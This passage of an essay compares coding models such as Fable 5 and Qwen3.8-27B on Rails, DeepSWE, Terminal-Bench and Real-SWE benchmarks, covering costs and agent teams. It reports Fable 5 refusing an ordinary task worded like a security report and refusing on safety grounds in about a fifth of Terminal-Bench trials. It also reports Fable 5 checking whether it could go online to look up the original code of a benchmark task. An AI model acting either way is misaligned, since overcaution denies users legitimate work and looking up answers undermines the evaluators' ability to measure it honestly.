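Someone also has to keep the system running. McNulty and Copeland (2026), in *How Caktus Runs and Uses Local Models*, describe a software consultancy that serves two open-weight models from a workstation with two high-end graphics cards. They count the time spent configuring, benchmarking and maintaining it as a real cost, and say the arrangement won't suit everyone. A team of agents adds a harness to maintain, and its prompts and limits may need changing whenever the model changes.

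Caktus accepts these costs mainly for privacy. A coding agent may send a client's code to whichever company hosts the model, and some of the firm's clients forbid that. Having its own machine lets the firm keep code and data on a private network and depend less on other companies' policies. The machine's owner can also keep using the same version of Qwen3.8-27B for years, whereas a Fable customer has to accept Anthropic's decisions about price and availability.

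These advantages come from running the model locally. Memdoor's developer sent the requests through OpenRouter, so that setup lacked the privacy of a local model, and at 72 cents an attempt it wasn't clearly cheaper than Fable 5. Fable 5's price hardly matters to a firm that can't send its code to an outside company. For that firm, a more useful comparison is with the other models it could run on the same card.

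## Whether the result carries over to other programming work

Most programmers spend their working day changing existing software. The August harness can't do that because its workers can't search a codebase or run commands. A team designed for larger codebases could do both, but its work would be harder to divide and check than contest problems are.

### A contest problem and a billing fault

The XOR problem from AtCoder contest 396 suits a team well. The problem statement contains every rule. Suppose the task is to find three numbers, a, b and c, with the smallest possible sum, such that a XOR b is 1 and b XOR c is 1. Once a solver chooses a, the conditions determine the other two. Choosing a = 0 gives 0, 1, 0, which sum to 1, and a = 1 gives 1, 0, 1, which sum to 2, so 0 is better. For larger numbers, the program handles each binary digit separately. It sets the digit to 0 in one number,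 works out the same digit in every number linked to it, and flips them all if more than half are 1s.

The solution takes a few dozen lines, so one worker can write the whole thing and another can read it all. It doesn't have to fit into existing code, and a slow but simple second program can check its sums on small inputs within seconds.

Specific Labs' *Introducing Real-SWE* (2026) describes a task very different from LiveCodeBench problems, taken from a benchmark that uses private code licensed from companies. A billing service is issuing every invoice without tax, and the agent has to fix it. Some businesses on the platform set their own tax rate, some need a rate from an outside provider based on the buyer's address, and some charge no tax. Exempt customers never pay tax. The service must use the provider's test or live system, depending on the business's account. If the provider rejects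 an address, the service must report the problem and still issue the invoice. Once the customer has paid, it must file the sale with the provider under the invoice's number.

The instruction is one paragraph long, and the agent has to find the other details it needs in the code, such as where the service records exemptions. An incomplete fix can easily look finished. For example, a program that applies a business's own rate without checking for exemptions will pass any test that uses an ordinary customer. Similarly, one that always contacts the provider's test system will pass every test run from a test account, and the company may not notice the error until its tax returns don't match its sales.

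Several attempts can share such an oversight, a problem that *EGSS* (2026), a paper on choosing among several fixes, calls a consensus error.

An agent's own tests can also leave most of the required behavior unchecked. In *When Are Parallel Subagents Effective for Coding?*, Lyu, Yin and Zhang (2026) asked GPT-5.6 Sol, a larger relative of Terra and Luna, to rebuild a database tool called skeema. The agent's tests never connected to a database. They passed, and the agent stopped while many hidden tests were still failing.

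### The two models on the same Rails tasks

The Rails project's tests are the cleanest comparison of Fable 5 and Qwen3.8-27B on existing code, because every model works alone in the same simple harness, with a command line as its only tool. The 21 tasks all use Writebook, an application for publishing books on the web, and include fixing bugs, security flaws, slow pages and an unreliable test suite, as well as adding small features. The models have no internet access, and hidden tests check their work.

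Each model attempted every task three times. *Agents on Rails* (Kryukov and Petrov, 2026), published on 2 September, reports that Fable 5 solved the task in 57 of its 63 runs (90 per cent) and Qwen3.8-27B in 48 (76 per cent).

| Model | Runs solved (per cent) | Median minutes per run | Cost of all 63 runs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fable 5 | 90 | 6.8 | $146 |
| GLM 5.3 Flash | 83 | not reported | $3.31 |
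| Qwen3.8-27B | 76 | 27 | not reported |
| GPT-5.6 Luna, default effort | 73 | 3.3 | $0.91 |

A gap of nine runs over 21 tasks is only moderate evidence by itself. However, Fable 5 refused to do one task, which was worded like a security report, and this accounted for three of its six failures. It succeeded in 57 of 60 runs on the other 20 tasks, so the overall scores probably understate its lead in programming skill.

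Qwen3.8-27B was also very slow. When Dementyev, Kryukov and Petrov (2026) added it to the tests in August, they had to raise the time limit from 30 minutes to 60. They still called the result impressive for a model that might run on a laptop.

The hidden tests don't measure whether a model uses the features Rails provides, and the models differ widely on this. Each task depends on one such feature, which the description doesn't name. Fable 5 used that feature unprompted in 35 per cent of its runs, and Qwen3.8-27B in 7.9 per cent, the lowest share of any model. A hand-written substitute can pass the tests just as well, but the programmers who own the code then have to maintain that substitute.

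A harness can supply some of this knowledge. When Kryukov and Petrov gave Luna the Rails guides and documentation, it used the built-in features more often, but its score barely changed. Raising its reasoning effort helped much more. At the highest setting they tried, it scored 89 per cent and cost $2.34 per pass through the tasks. A cheap model working alone can therefore come very close to Fable 5 on this kind of work. Qwen3.8-27B already runs at its highest effort by default, so it would need another way to improve, such as repeated attempts or a better harness.

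The tasks that separated the models most had less definite requirements. One required account erasure in the spirit of Europe's privacy law, with no clear point when the work was done. The first eight models tested solved it in 8 of 24 runs. The hardest task involved deleting embedded images, where an obvious bug hid a second one.

### Harder benchmarks

Qwen's model card includes results on three harder benchmarks, and Fable 5 has a score on each. None of the pairs used the same harness on both sides, as far as the published descriptions show:

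| Benchmark | Qwen3.8-27B (per cent) | Its harness | Fable 5 (per cent) | Its harness |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SWE-bench Pro | 61.7 | Claude Code | 80 | not specified |
| DeepSWE 1.1 | 42.2 | Claude Code | 70 | mini-SWE-agent |
| Terminal-Bench 2.1 | 73.0 | Terminus | 84.3 | mini-SWE-agent |

Claude Code is Anthropic's own coding agent, and mini-SWE-agent is a minimal one that researchers often use for comparisons.

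SWE-bench Pro consists of problems from actively maintained projects, and the fixes usually span several files. Qwen corrected faulty tasks in the benchmark before running it, so its score of 61.7 comes from a slightly different test than Fable 5's 80.

The two models' Terminal-Bench scores come from the same version of the benchmark, a set of 89 command-line tasks, but the difference in harness favours Fable 5. Anthropic stopped using the Terminus-2 harness because it caused 2.7 times as many timeouts as mini-SWE-agent at high reasoning effort. Fable 5's score of 84.3 also includes tasks finished by the older Claude Opus 4.8, which took over in the 20.9 per cent of trials where Fable 5 refused on safety grounds. Opus 4.8 scored 82.7 by itself, so 84.3 is a poor measure of what Fable 5 can do.

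DeepSWE provides the best evidence of the three. According to Epoch AI, its tasks cover 91 open-source projects in five languages. Its designers limited contamination by writing the tasks from scratch and never contributing the solutions to the projects. Agents also work without internet access, which matters for Fable 5. Snorkel AI's *Adapting Senior SWE-Bench for more benchmark-aware models* (2026) includes a transcript from a different benchmark in which Fable 5 recognised a task as a change to a public project and checked whether it could go online to see the original code.

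*DeepSWE v1.1* (2026) reports that Fable 5 scored 70 per cent at maximum effort. Fable 5's lead of about 28 points over Qwen3.8-27B is probably too large for the harness alone to explain. *Does your harness matter more than your model?*, from the Belgian research centre imec, reports a test of Qwen3.8-27B on 64 SWE-bench Pro tasks in three popular coding agents. The model solved 33 in Claude Code, 31 in Codex and 28 in Pi, differences that chance could easily produce. The best result, 52 per cent, is about 10 points below the model card's 61.7. The choice of tasks or Qwen's corrections to the benchmark could explain that gap.

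The small model had a much larger cost advantage in imec's test than in the contest experiment. Running all 64 tasks on one rented graphics card, eight at a time, cost between $9 and $10.26. imec estimates that the same workload would cost about $98 at Anthropic's prices. A single Qwen agent therefore cost about a tenth as much, whereas the Qwen team in August cost 78 per cent as much as Fable 5. But Qwen agents sometimes got stuck here too. In some runs with Pi, one or two agents repeated themselves until they reached a four-hour limit. imec left those runs out of its averages, though a customer would have paid for them.

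Scores on contest problems are a poor guide to performance on other programming work. Qwen3.8-27B and the slightly older Qwen3.7-Plus are less than a point apart on LiveCodeBench, but on DeepSWE Qwen3.8-27B scores 42.2 and Qwen3.7-Plus scores 14.2.

### Teams on larger programs

Neither the August harness nor Memdoor's team-solve has a published result on a large codebase. The closest test is *AsynCodeBench* (2026), which compares single agents with four kinds of team on software whose parts depend on one another. A single Qwen3.5-27B passed 42.1 per cent of the tests, and a team of the same model with a manager passed 59.2 per cent.

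With newer models of the same size, the single agent improved faster than the teams. Qwen3.6-27B alone passed 57.4 per cent of the tasks and Qwen3.8-27B alone passed 93.6 per cent, so a team of Qwen3.8-27B could gain at most 6.4 points. These tasks were apparently too easy for the newest model to need much help, but a team might still help on harder ones.

Lyu and colleagues found a similar decline with larger models. Their agents wrote whole programs, either from a written specification (the NL2Repo benchmark) or by imitating a program they could run but whose code they couldn't see (ProgramBench). Letting a main agent delegate work to others running in parallel raised GPT-5.6 Sol's score on 30 random tasks from each benchmark, from 67.7 to 70.6 per cent on NL2Repo and from 76.2 to 77.4 per cent on ProgramBench, at more than three times the cost. At equal spending, the single agent did as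 well or better. With the much cheaper Luna as the helper, the team scored about two points below Sol working alone on both benchmarks and still cost more.

Teams did better on the hard ProgramBench tasks, where they gained 8.8 points on average. A single agent made most of that gain, 6.7 points, when given one extra sentence telling it to examine the existing program's behaviour before writing any code. This raised the cost by 50 per cent, compared with 275 per cent for the team. With the two later GPT models, the team's advantage fell to 6.0 and then 2.8 points, and the newest single agent already checked its work for longer before stopping.

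On NL2Repo, hard tasks did not benefit more from extra agents than the others did. Lyu and colleagues suggest this may be because there is no existing program to compare against. If they are right, extra agents help mainly when they have a reliable way to check their work, as they do on most contest problems.

Small models can also fix more real bugs by making repeated attempts, if the harness chooses well among them. *SWE-World* (2026) reports that a 32-billion-parameter model's score on SWE-bench Verified rose from 55.0 to 68.2 per cent when another model chose among eight attempts by predicting test results. With two other selection models, the score reached only 59.4 and 59.6 per cent. *Agentic Rubrics as Contextual Verifiers for SWE Agents* (2026) reports that choosing at random among 16 attempts by Qwen3-Coder-30B gave a score of 39.6 per cent on the same benchmark, while picking a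 correct attempt whenever there was one would have given 65.6 per cent.

Mixed teams, in which a large model manages small ones, have sometimes done very poorly. In *Beyond Benchmarks*, Jain (2026) had Claude Opus 5.5 delegate small TypeScript tasks to open-weight models on a laptop. On one set of tasks, Opus succeeded in all 15 sessions when it wrote the code itself. When it delegated to Qwen3-Coder-30B, it succeeded in 12 of 15 sessions under one form of delegation and 14 of 15 under another. On a second set, it succeeded in all 45 sessions alone, in 12 of 45 with Nvidia's Nemotron Cascade 2 as the worker, and in none with Qwen3-Coder. Delegation also cost more in Opus fees per success than having Opus do the work.

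The harness caused some of the failures by rejecting 36 programs only because the worker had removed an underscore from the start of a parameter's name. When Jain later ran those programs unchanged, 19 passed the hidden tests. These workers were also weaker than Qwen3.8-27B, and one person wrote all the tasks, so the results are better evidence of how delegation can fail than of how often it will.

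### How much a good harness can make up for

Some developers now expect small models with good harnesses to be enough for most coding. Sukhareva (2026), in *How a Small Open Model Beat a Frontier LLM*, cites an independent researcher who got 90.0 per cent on SWE-bench Verified from Qwen3.6-27B in Claude Code. Claude Sonnet 4.6's published score was 79.6 per cent. But Sukhareva warns that small models with scores like these may not feel better to use.

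SWE-bench Verified is weak support for such a broad claim. OpenAI's *Why we no longer evaluate SWE-bench Verified* argues that scores increasingly depend on how much of the benchmark a model saw in training. The Rails results are better evidence. Qwen3.8-27B alone solved three-quarters of a set of realistic small tasks, and Luna nearly matched Fable 5 once it had more time to reason. A cheap model may well be enough for a programmer whose tasks are small and whose project has good tests.

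The opposing view is that larger models keep their lead where answers are hard to check. The difference in knowledge of Rails supports this view, as does the DeepSWE gap, since agents there don't see the tests that decide their score. FrontierCode, a benchmark of 150 changes to open-source projects, offers little support for it. The grading covers the quality of the code as well as whether it works, but Fable 5 led on the hardest tasks mainly because more of its code worked, and better style added little. Fable 5 scored 29.3 per cent on those tasks, Opus 4.8 13.4 and OpenAI's GPT-5.5 5.7. The shares of solutions that met the essential requirements, mostly hidden tests, were almost the same, at 30.2, 14.5 and 6.4 per cent.

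Even the strongest models were far from reliable on the private company code in Real-SWE. Specific Labs ran eight models eight times on each of ten tasks, using their makers' usual coding agents or similar ones. The best model, Fable 5.1, succeeded in 38.8 per cent of its runs. Kimi K3 had matched Fable 5 on the Rails tasks at 90 per cent, but succeeded in only 18.8 per cent of its runs on Real-SWE. GPT-5.6 Sol scored 84 per cent on the Rails tasks and 16.2 per cent on Real-SWE.

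Specific Labs tested neither Fable 5 nor Qwen3.8-27B, and ten tasks are too few for a firm ranking. The models also ranked quite differently on Rails, where the open-weight GLM 5.3 trailed both Kimi K3 and Sol. On Real-SWE it beat them both with 28.8 per cent. So we can't predict from Qwen3.8-27B's Rails score how it would do on Real-SWE, although it would be surprising if it solved most of the tasks.

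These tasks are both difficult and hard to check, and the published results don't separate the two causes. A company could make the work easier to check by writing thorough tests before assigning it. For the billing fault, those tests would have to cover exempt customers, rejected addresses and both the tax provider's systems. Someone who knew the business well enough to write them would already have done much of the work the agent found difficult.
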